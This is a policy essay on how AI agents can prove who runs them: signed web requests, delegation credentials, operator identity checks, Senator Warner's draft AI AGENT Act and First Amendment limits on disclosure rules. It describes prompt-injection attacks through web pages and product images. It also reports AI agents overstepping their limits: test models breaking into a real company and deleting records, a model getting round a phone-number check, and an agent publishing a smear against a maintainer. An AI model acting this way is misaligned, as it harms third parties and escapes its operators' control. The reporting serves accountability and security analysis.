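The main security threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email. On Amazon, instructions hidden in a product photograph might make an assistant order something for a stranger or post a fake review. A label would not prevent this, but it would let Amazon apply extra checks when the assistant was active, such as asking Ana to confirm a new delivery address herself. Educated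 Guesswork nonetheless calls it odd that Amazon would sue over such a risk, since ordinary browsers also have flaws that attackers can use.

The advertising argument is better because it depends only on knowing whether a person is looking. Companies pay Amazon to show advertisements to people. When an assistant loads a page, Amazon has to detect the visit and leave it out of the bill, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Labeling the assistant's visits accurately would improve the count without revealing anything about Ana. But Amazon also has a strong interest in people continuing to do their own browsing, since it made $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's complaints about Perplexity may be right, but Perplexity may also be right that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" and influencing what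 people buy, as it said in a public reply to Amazon's demand letter (Digital Commerce 360 (2025)).

### Why civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity

EFF's brief focuses on who would control the web if companies could decide which software their visitors use. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices on other sites. A rival that does could send customers elsewhere, so Amazon has a commercial reason to exclude it. EFF cites an estimate that limits on airfare-comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. It also warns that websites could use the same power to forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people rely on.

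The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued that if a cease-and-desist letter could turn an automated visit into a crime, a company that disliked a journalist's or researcher's investigation could use one to stop it. Their brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found people had cancelled, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies of the social network X, often because they feared a lawsuit.

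These arguments oppose punishing people under an anti-hacking law, and not all of them count against requiring a label. A price-comparison agent could announce itself and do the same work if Amazon were not allowed to turn it away. But some research wouldn't work if the program had to identify itself. ProPublica's journalists used a program that imitated an ordinary shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's rankings hid the best deals from many customers. If the program had announced itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. A disclosure rule would therefore need an exception for such testing even if it guaranteed every agent a right to enter, as Senator Warner's bill would try to do on large platforms.

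Without such a guarantee, a label mostly helps the website. Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block its assistant if it identified itself, since Amazon had said so. A voluntary system will have trouble getting agents to identify themselves if websites block the ones that do.

### Who answers for the assistant

If the assistant is a tool, the operator is the first person to consider responsible for its visits. Amazon needs no new identity system to trace purchases to Ana, because her account already identifies her. But the account would also identify her if a hidden instruction made the assistant order ten kettles for a stranger, which she would not have intended. Smith did not decide who should bear that loss. The label Amazon wanted could protect customers too, because a record that the assistant was active might help Ana prove that she had not placed the order herself.

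The ruling also distinguishes the person who visits a site from the company that decides how the visiting software identifies itself. Ana accesses Amazon, but Perplexity chose to send Chrome's name, and she may never have heard of a user-agent string. The Ninth Circuit neither required assistants to identify themselves nor gave them a right not to, so a legislature could still require disclosure. For a commercial product like Comet, it would make more sense to place that duty on the provider than on the customer.

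## How an agent can prove who it is: signed requests and delegation credentials

Comet could pass for Chrome because a user-agent string is text that any program can copy. Cryptographic signatures are much harder to fake, and a law requiring agents to identify themselves would probably rely on them. A signed web request lets a site check which provider's software is visiting, and a delegation credential lets it also check that somebody has given the software permission to act.

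### Signing a web request

The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is designing signatures for automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the group's current draft. Meunier and Major work for Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and Google.

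An agent's provider generates a private key, which it uses to sign requests, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its website.

When the agent requests a page, it attaches the directory's address, a list of what it has signed, and the signature. The signature must cover the name of the site or the full address of the page, along with the directory's address, the time of signing and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key from the directory and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. It can store the key for later visits. If the directory is unreachable and the site has no stored key, Meunier and Major recommend treating the visitor as unverified rather than the signature as false.

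Sites recognise the provider by its directory's address, so the provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation. It can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and move to a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this because their scheme is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so a law aimed at fraud would need additional measures.

Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the site's name and the directory's address, it will work for any other request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The interceptor could then take the signature from an agent's timetable search in the morning and attach it to their own order that afternoon.

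The agent can prevent most of this by also signing the page's address and a digest of the request's contents, a short code that changes if the contents change. It can add a number that the site will accept only once. These protections are optional. Cloudflare engineer Patton (2025) worried that the signatures might not be secure enough and proposed tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it. The September 2026 draft does not require that.

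A stolen private key is more dangerous than a copied signature, because the thief can sign new requests. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but sites will accept the key until they refresh their stored copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, and the draft provides no faster way to cancel a key.

### Adding the person's permission

A signed request typically lets the site identify the agent's provider, which is level 2 of the four levels of agent identity. Meunier and Major leave delegation for a separate standard. They also warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

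South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to link the agent to its operator. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another, or give an app access to their calendar. Their design uses three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data:

- An identity provider, such as Google, signs a token about the user, as it does for an ordinary login.
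- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user registers the agent with the identity provider, where sites can look it up.
- The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a site can check whether the user has cancelled it.

Few people would write those limits in a formal language. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate an ordinary instruction into precise rules, which the user reviews before signing. They concede that users may miss a mistake in the translation, and may approve requests without reading them if an agent asks too often. They recommend basing the rules mainly on which accounts, files and websites an agent may access. Ordinary software can enforce such rules even if someone tricks the agent.

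### Fifty euros, one site, one hour

A site could combine signed requests with delegation credentials. Suppose Marta lets her agent spend up to €50 on one train company's website between 14:00 and 15:00.

1. Marta logs in to her identity provider, where she has already registered the agent. The provider signs a token for her account.
2. The agent turns her instruction into rules: this website only, no more than €50 in total, nothing after 15:00. Marta reads them and her phone signs the delegation token.
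3. At 14:10 the agent requests the timetable, signing with its provider's key. The train company checks the signature. It has no need to know about Marta yet, so the agent doesn't send her token.
4. At 14:15 the agent orders a €38 ticket and includes the delegation token. It adds a second signature with a key of its own, so that other copies of the same product can't use Marta's permission. This signature covers the token and a digest of the order, which prevents anyone from attaching the token to a different order.
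5. The company checks all the signatures, the website's name, the time and the price. It also checks that Marta has not cancelled. It then sells the ticket and records that €12 remains.
6. At 14:20 the agent tries to buy a €20 upgrade, and the company refuses.

The spending limit depends on the company's records, because the token doesn't change when the agent spends money. If the agent sent two €38 orders at the same moment, the company might approve both before recording either, and Marta would have spent €76. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for people, organisations and agents, avoids this by reserving the money before issuing a credential that works for one transaction. Payment companies are working on related systems, such as Google's, which ties the user's signed permission to the contents of a transaction.

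A €50 limit across every shop on the internet would be harder to enforce because no single shop would see the total. A bank or another intermediary would have to track it, and would learn where Marta's agent shops.

The identity provider may learn this too. South and colleagues acknowledge that it could track agents across services, and suggest giving each site a different pseudonym. The agent could also present a credential that reveals only the facts a site needs, without involving the identity provider. A short expiry time also helps. If the permission lasts an hour, the train company might reasonably skip the cancellation check for a cheap ticket, and the identity provider would then have one less record of Marta's shopping.

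### What the train company still can't tell

| Question | What the credentials establish |
|---|---|
| Whose software is this? | The address where its provider publishes its keys. The company may know nothing else about the provider |
| Who gave permission? | The holder of an account at an identity provider. Marta's legal name only if the provider has checked it and passes it on |
| Did Marta sign the rules herself? | Only that somebody with control of her key did |
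| Is the order within the rules? | Yes, if the site, time and total all fit |
| Is it the ticket she wanted? | Nothing. A €38 ticket to the wrong city would pass |
| Who wrote the instructions the agent is following? | Nothing. They may have come from Marta or from a hostile web page |

If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to buy the ticket in a stranger's name, every check still succeeds. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid. Secure hardware can confirm that the agent's code is unchanged, but the attacker has changed only what the agent reads. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record of which model an agent runs and how it normally behaves. That record might expose a provider that secretly swapped the model, but it might not reveal a single fraudulent ticket order, which looks much like an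 honest one.

The limits are more useful than the signatures here, because the attacker can spend at most €50, and only on trains. The limits give less protection when an agent speaks for someone, since permission to post a single comment is enough to publish a libel.

Shops also sell to human customers without being able to tell whether they have been deceived. The delegation token could be useful evidence for either side in a dispute over who bears the loss. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be bound by what their representative reasonably seemed to have permission to do. If the company sold Marta's agent a €90 ticket, her token would show that the company had no reason to think she had agreed. If it sold the agent a €38 ticket to the wrong city, the token would make her complaint harder to win.

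### Permission passed from one agent to another

Marta's agent might hire a second agent to book the seat. A sound system would let it pass on permission to spend €20 but never €60. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reviews several newer designs that enforce this with cryptography, so that an agent passing on a token can add restrictions but can't remove any. In other designs, an intermediary holds the user's passwords and carries out only the operation the user approved, so a hijacked agent has no password to steal.

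Cancelling permission is more complicated when several agents are involved. If Marta withdraws her agent's authority, the second agent should stop working for her, but it may be working for other people too. The VERA system keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of permission still supports it. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent may also continue its task after the first changes its plan.

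Investigators would also need records from every organisation in the chain. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents. No standard ensures that logs from different companies can be matched. If a third agent buys the wrong ticket, the train company may be able to prove which key signed the order but not find out whose instruction led to it.

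### The case for giving every agent an ID

A site might also want to know whether an agent has caused trouble elsewhere. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance an ID, comparable to an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created.

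Suppose an agent malfunctions and floods several forums with spam. Each forum can block it separately, but a shared ID would let all of them report the same agent to its provider, which could shut it down. Or suppose a criminal's agent creates dozens of other agents, spread across several providers, to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records their IDs, the police could trace them back to the original agent and then to the person running it.

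Chan and colleagues think IDs might only save time in the telephone case, because investigators could often trace IP addresses instead. A criminal could run agents without IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect them. They recommend limited experiments, and they think agents without IDs should keep access to services, perhaps at a slower rate. If governments or companies do require IDs, they would start with large payments and services that let agents contact people. Such a requirement would be much narrower than a law requiring every agent to identify itself before reading a page.

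They also concede substantial privacy risks. Even if an ID contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who runs it. Websites could use the ID to track an agent across the internet, much as they use cookies to track people. If the provider kept a list connecting IDs to customer accounts, hackers could steal it or a government could demand it. Once IDs existed, companies might press for more information, then use it to rank customers and turn some away unfairly.

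Long-lasting IDs meant to help find malfunctioning agents could also make agents easier to attack. In the later *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that someone who knows which services an agent often uses could plant hostile instructions there.

### Unfinished standards

The IETF working group adopted its draft on request signatures on 1 September 2026 and can still change it. Developers have already written software for the draft, so a legislature could plausibly require signatures of this kind before the standard is final.

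Standards for delegation are further behind. Otsuka and colleagues describe another IETF draft, AIMS, that combines existing standards to identify both an agent and its owner. In April 2026 the draft's security section still read "TODO Security". By then NIST had published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which covers authentication, permissions, reliable records, prompt injection and governance, but it had not told companies how to build any of this. NIST had also started a wider programme on agent standards in February.

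Otsuka and colleagues identify five gaps that they think engineering alone won't close. Nobody can verify an agent's intent, reliably trace responsibility through a chain of agents, or be sure that a credential belongs to a single copy of an agent that hasn't been hijacked. Organisations see too little of what their agents do, and nobody knows what resources so much checking would require. In a survey they cite, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents.

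Better cryptography doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and investigation. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the contents of a credential, but a record of the check can still show when and where an agent was active. Otsuka and colleagues found no system that fully meets the needs of both privacy and investigation. They suggest using strong checks only for risky actions, which in Marta's case would mean checking the purchase but not the timetable search.

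### Who decides which agents to recognise

A train company that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar address still has to decide whether to admit the agent. It is unlikely to investigate thousands of providers, so it will probably rely on somebody else's list. Whoever keeps a widely used list could then leave out a competitor or charge for inclusion. Cloudflare would be well placed to keep such a list, since the draft allows an intermediary to check signatures on a website's behalf.

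Even a fair list could favour large companies. Otsuka and colleagues warn that blocking unrecognised agents by default favours organisations with the staff to manage credentials, whether or not their agents are more trustworthy. People who can't meet the requirements may keep using agents through unmonitored channels.

Supporters of open directories can reply that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to publish a key. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let each agent publish a card giving its keys, identity, purpose and expected number of requests. Meunier and Major describe lists that link to these directories, with each site fetching the keys from the agent's own address. Several organisations could publish competing lists, and an agent dropped from one would keep its keys and its reputation with sites that already knew it.

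This reply is convincing about the keys but less so about the lists. Open directories make it easy to start a rival list, but websites don't have to use it. If most sites accept the default list from the company that screens their traffic, a valid signature will do little for an agent that isn't on it.

Website encryption is a partly encouraging precedent. Browsers began warning people about sites without security certificates, which could have shut out small publishers, but a service called Let's Encrypt automated issuing the certificates. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own agents. But Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that someone controls a web address, which software can do, whereas deciding whether an agent deserves access takes judgment, and the agent's own card is weak evidence.

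Sites could reduce the gatekeeper's power by admitting unlisted agents at a limited rate, but a law that treated a place on an approved list as proof of compliance could increase it.

If Ana ran her own agent, she could publish a key on her website or through a hosting service, but the key's address would be hers alone, so every site could recognise her agent each time it visited. Customers of a large provider could share one address and be much harder to tell apart.

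## Identity checks on the people who run agents

A law could require AI and cloud companies to check Ana's identity when she signs up for an AI model or rents a server to run one, instead of making her agent carry a credential from site to site. The ticket seller would get no new information, but the AI or cloud company would know her name and could give it to investigators. This is a form of identity escrow. Some AI companies already run such checks, and the US government has proposed requiring cloud companies to run them.

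### What AI companies ask for

OpenAI verifies some of the organisations that connect their own software to its models. Although OpenAI calls this "organization verification", it still involves a person's government-issued identity document. OpenAI may refuse if the photograph doesn't match a selfie or the details don't fit the account. It also occasionally asks individual users for identification and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

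Anthropic introduced a similar check for some users of its Claude models in April 2026. TechRadar reported that it applies to "certain capabilities" and that Anthropic described it as part of its "routine platform integrity checks". Users must show an original, physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic says that Persona, the verification company Discord also tried, collects and holds the document and a selfie, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them. This keeps the identity documents off Anthropic's own systems, though the Discord breach also involved a contractor.

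Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences, even though a digital ID can reveal one fact and hide the rest. A less revealing check would be enough for some purposes, such as stopping a banned customer from opening a second account, which would require only a lasting pseudonym for each person. Anthropic would need a name it could recover only to help the police or a victim find someone.

People can also lose more privacy by giving their name to an AI company than by giving it to a shop. The ticket seller knows about Ana's trip to Boston, but her agent's provider may have a record of every task she has given the agent, including her questions about an illness, and an identity check links her passport to that record.

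### The US proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers rent American servers, use them briefly, then move to others. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not keep track of their customers, so investigators may be unable to get a customer's name even with a legal order.

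Cloud companies normally ask for an email address and a payment method. Under the proposal, they would also collect names, addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and look into anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. If a company couldn't verify a customer, it might have to monitor the account more closely or close it. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, the National Law Review reports. The rule is meant for foreign customers, but a company can't tell who is foreign without learning something about everyone, just as a website can't keep children out without checking adults too.

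The proposal had apparently not become a final rule by early December 2026. Public comments closed in April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing them.

Its legal basis has also weakened. The proposal relied on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the national emergency behind the 2021 order, which covers the basic customer check. But President Trump has revoked the 2023 order, which explicitly called for foreign resellers to verify their customers. Without that requirement, the rule would do less about the resellers the Bureau complained about.

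A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires overseas data centres to investigate some of their customers as part of US controls on advanced chips. The deciding factor is whether a customer or its parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule concerns companies that buy large amounts of computing power, and it would not reveal who had rented one server to run an agent.

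### Anthropic's tests: a known operator

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a contractor's test environment had left them connected. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

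Anthropic was both the provider and the operator, so an identity check would not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as planned. It also found that its newer monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident with a government operator, the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took unauthorised actions online.

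Knowing the operator's identity did little to speed up the response, because Anthropic didn't know what its own agents had done. It searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents on 30 July, but the search missed a fourth from January, which Anthropic found only in August. If the agents had signed their requests, a victim who noticed the intrusion in January could have contacted Anthropic then. But developers are unlikely to give a signing key to an agent they don't expect to reach the internet.

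Knowing who operates an agent helps most with redress. Anthropic notified everyone affected, so they know which company to ask for compensation. It also agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine its records and question its staff for at least eight weeks. Victims could get none of this if nobody could find the operator.

In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 got past a weak identity check. It needed an email address to open an account on a public software repository, and it tried to get a phone number to register the address. When that failed, it used a free email service instead. The phone requirement stopped the model at one company but did not keep it out of the repository.

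### The Matplotlib case: an operator nobody could find

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account evidently run by an AI agent, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his website The Shamblog.

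Six days after the post appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh can't verify this account. He puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote the post while pretending to be an agent at 5%.

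An identity check at sign-up would probably not have stopped the operator from starting the experiment. Fixing bugs in scientific software sounds harmless, and someone with that plan could have shown a genuine passport. But a check might have made the operator more careful. They had told the agent to answer comments without asking first, and people may be less willing to take that risk when their name is on file.

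Finding the operator sooner would have made more difference to the response. While Shambaugh had nobody to contact, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences. Once the operator came forward, he asked them to shut it down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub soon went inactive. He didn't need the operator's name to make that request. A service that forwarded urgent complaints would have been enough, as long as the operator read them. Identity checks at the model companies would have been less useful, since each company saw only part of the agent's work and might not have connected its customer to the blog post.

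But Shambaugh would have needed the operator's name to sue for defamation. On The Shamblog he called the agent "untraceable", which may be too strong. A court could have ordered GitHub to hand over the agent's account records, and those might have led to the company whose server ran the agent. This would have taken time and money, though, and the records could have led only to a disposable email address. He would have been more likely to identify the operator if a cloud company had hosted the agent and verified its customers' identities.

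Even if Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he would have had to persuade a court that the operator was responsible for a post they said they had never read. He wants laws on both tracing operators and holding them liable, and tracing would achieve much less without liability. He also found clues to the operator's identity but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt. That risk is a good reason to release an operator's name through a court instead of displaying it on the agent's profile.

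### Resold access and models anyone can run

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It attributed their lower cost largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). An open model is one that anybody can download and run. An API lets a customer's software use an AI company's model, and an illegal reseller sells that access to people the company never approved.

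The table shows whom a check could identify in each case, assuming that the documents are genuine.

| How the attacker gets a model | Whom the AI company can identify | Whom a cloud company can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account with an AI company | The attacker | The attacker, if the agent runs on a rented server |
| Buys access from a reseller | The reseller, or whoever owns the account | The attacker, if the agent runs on a rented server |
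| Runs an open model on a rented server | Nobody | The attacker, or a reseller of server space |
| Runs an open model on their own computer | Nobody | Nobody |

Attackers can avoid an identity check by getting access through a reseller, much as teenagers can avoid an age check by borrowing an adult's proof of age. The AI company may have checked a real passport, but it belongs to somebody else. The check still has some value, because the company can close the account and investigators can look for the reseller, whose records might lead to the attackers. But if the reseller is using a hijacked account, the name on it leads investigators only to the account's owner, who is also a victim.

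Open models put a firmer limit on identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that once a developer releases one, people can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it on private systems where nobody monitors them. The developer has no customer to check, and governments can't recall the copies. The only check left may be one by a cloud company. The American proposal would cover foreigners who rent from American companies, but not American customers, people who rent from foreign companies or anyone with a powerful enough computer at home.

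Better security would have protected victims more than identity checks. According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Fixing a weakness also keeps out attackers whom identity checks would miss. Attackers' current tools are easy to detect, so an organisation can quickly block an intruder without knowing who it is. Identifying the attacker matters later, for an arrest or a claim for damages, but the attacker may live in a country that won't cooperate.

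### Whether checks still raise attackers' costs

Supporters of operator checks can reply that a check doesn't have to stop every attacker to be worthwhile. An attacker who can't sign up under a real name has to borrow an identity, pay a reseller or settle for a weaker model. Each takes time or money and may leave evidence.

Some evidence supports this. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who said that restricted access and high costs had been among the barriers keeping criminals from adopting AI. The trade in illegal access also supports it, because some customers presumably couldn't get their own accounts, though others may just have wanted a lower price. But this evidence doesn't separate the effect of identity checks from that of other obstacles, such as the price of the models and AI companies' monitoring. The researchers also said the barriers were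 starting to fall, as open models catch up and underground markets sell models without safeguards.

Checks may do more good when they cover only the strongest models. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen were in two closed models in April 2026. Keeping such models from unidentified customers for even a few months could give software companies time to fix flaws. This supports identity checks for people who use the most dangerous capabilities more than it supports checks for everyone with a chatbot account.

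Identity checks could plausibly help investigators too. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that when attackers move quickly between servers, both they and their victims become harder to identify. If records showed that one customer had rented ten servers, investigators who found the first could look for the others and warn the people under attack. Even a false name might connect the servers if the attacker reused it.

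When the Bureau first asked for comments in 2021, some commenters said attackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. The software trade group SIIA later made a similar objection and added that the rule would be costly, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. SIIA has an interest in the outcome because its members would bear some of those costs. Identity checks may also still deter some attackers even if skilled ones evade them, just as age checks may still have an effect even though some people use VPNs.

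A stronger objection is that one stolen or borrowed identity could serve thousands of agents, just as one lent proof of age could serve many minors. An AI company could limit how much each newly verified customer can do, so that a large attack would need many identities instead of one. Ana, whose agent buys a few train tickets a month, would be unlikely to reach the limit.

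## The draft AI AGENT Act and how US courts might review it

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal register of agent providers and give registered providers access to the largest online platforms. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and invited comments, according to his office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The introduced version has the same main parts as the draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, though details may have changed. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

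No court has ruled on a law like this one, so any prediction about how judges would treat it is an inference from older cases on subjects such as lawyers' advertisements, charity donors and political leaflets.

### Access in exchange for registration

The U.S. Senate draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including shops, social networks, financial services and AI services. Any user of such a platform could appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software the user has expressly authorised to act there in a documented, limited and revocable way. The agent could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user. The platform would have to maintain interfaces for outside agents, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares to a separate door.

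A platform that ran its own assistant would have to give competitors equivalent access. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. If it refused an agent access for security reasons, it would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC, allow a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, and accept the result of any appeal to the FTC.

An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used one of these interfaces. The FTC could accept self-attestation, in which providers declare that they follow the rules. The FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days, but the draft leaves unclear whether the agent could start work in the meantime. No certification body could belong to a single provider or platform, or earn most of its revenue from one. Certification would create a presumption,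 which the FTC could rebut, that a provider follows the rules. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that certification is not an absolute safe harbour.

Agents could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, sell the user's data or pass their authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Users could not waive these protections. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

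Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they do. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why. The draft requires only a record of the actions, which is easier to produce. But these records are meant for the customer, who can request them or tell the agent in advance to delete them. They would help Ana find out why her agent bought the wrong kettle, but might not help someone her agent had defrauded, because she could have told it to delete them.

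### No clause links an agent to its operator's name

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. No clause in the June draft requires this. The closest clauses would require the FTC to ensure that access requests are "verifiable" and to set up a way to check requests for user data. Another would require NIST to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. A delegation credential could satisfy all of these by proving that the account holder gave permission, without revealing who she is.

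CyberScoop could still be right in practice. Warner's draft leaves the FTC to decide whether to require names, and the agency might do so. Many platforms also already know their customers' names, as Amazon did.

The exception is people who run their own agents, since the draft treats them as providers. Ana would have to register if she ran her own agent, but her neighbour, who uses a commercial one, would not. The draft does not list what a registration must contain, but the FTC would probably ask for a name, since it would struggle to fine someone it can't identify. Some duties would also make little sense for Ana, who would have to ensure that her own agent was loyal to her and gave her its records.

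### What happens to an unregistered agent

The sponsor's summary and the draft differ on how much an unregistered agent would lose. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Warner's office, only registered agents could access large platforms. The draft requires registration only for using the special interfaces, and provides that a platform "may" refuse an agent whose provider has not registered. The registration clause also appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to interfaces described in subsection (a), while the duty to provide them is in subsection (b).

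The draft does not forbid unregistered agents from using a platform's ordinary website. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. If unregistered, such an agent would be in roughly the same position as now. The platform could try to exclude it through its terms of service, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon would offer some protection from anti-hacking law.

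In practice, unregistered agents might be worse off under the Act. A platform that now tolerates them could start requiring all agents to register or leave, and cite the Act when customers complained.

### What a government may make people disclose

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. Judges reviewing a disclosure requirement consider what a person must disclose, to whom, and in what setting.

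The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could make him mention the costs. The Court reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, so a rule requiring them to disclose it only has to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

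Even a factual notice can fail that test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled for pregnancy centres challenging a California law that made some centres announce that they had no medical licence. The state had no evidence that people were confused about this. The law would also have required a centre with a two-word billboard to add a 29-word notice, in as many as 13 languages.

States have less freedom to require disclosures outside commercial advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charity. It reasoned that forcing people to add something they would have left out changes the content of their speech. But it noted that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. That is a useful precedent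 for requiring an agent to disclose that it is software, because both rules reveal the speaker's status but not a name.

When only the government receives the information, courts are somewhat more lenient. The main recent case is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, which concerned California's demand that charities name their major donors. The majority did not agree on a single test, but held that the demand had to be at least narrowly tailored to an important interest. California received donor forms from tens of thousands of charities, seldom used them to start an investigation, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online.

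The table applies these cases to rules for agents. The last column is inference.

| What the law requires | Who learns it | Test a court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| An agent selling something discloses that it is software | The customer | *Zauderer*'s mild test |
| An agent posting an opinion discloses that it is software | Every reader | Uncertain. *Riley* supports a demanding test, but its remark about professional status helps the state |
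| An operator registers her name to get access for her agent | The government | The test from the donor case, if the judge thinks registration burdens speech at all |
| An operator's name appears on everything her agent posts | Every reader | Strict scrutiny |

### California's bot law

California passed the best-known bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in 2018. It prohibits passing a bot off as human to deceive people about the content of its messages, when the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability, and the disclosure does not have to name the operator.

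These limits make the law easier to defend. The sales provision is close to an ordinary ban on commercial deception, and the required disclosure is short and factual. The election provision is harder to defend because the First Amendment strongly protects political argument and the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A state could reply that voters deserve to know whether a large group of accounts belongs to that many separate people.

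The law scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo pointed out in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that a bot-labelling law could unmask people even if it never asks for names. If someone accuses a pseudonymous critic of running an unlabelled bot, she may have to prove that she is a person, and the easiest way may be to reveal who she is. This risk has probably grown since 2019, because readers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to recognise software. A credential showing only that a real person holds the account would reduce the risk.

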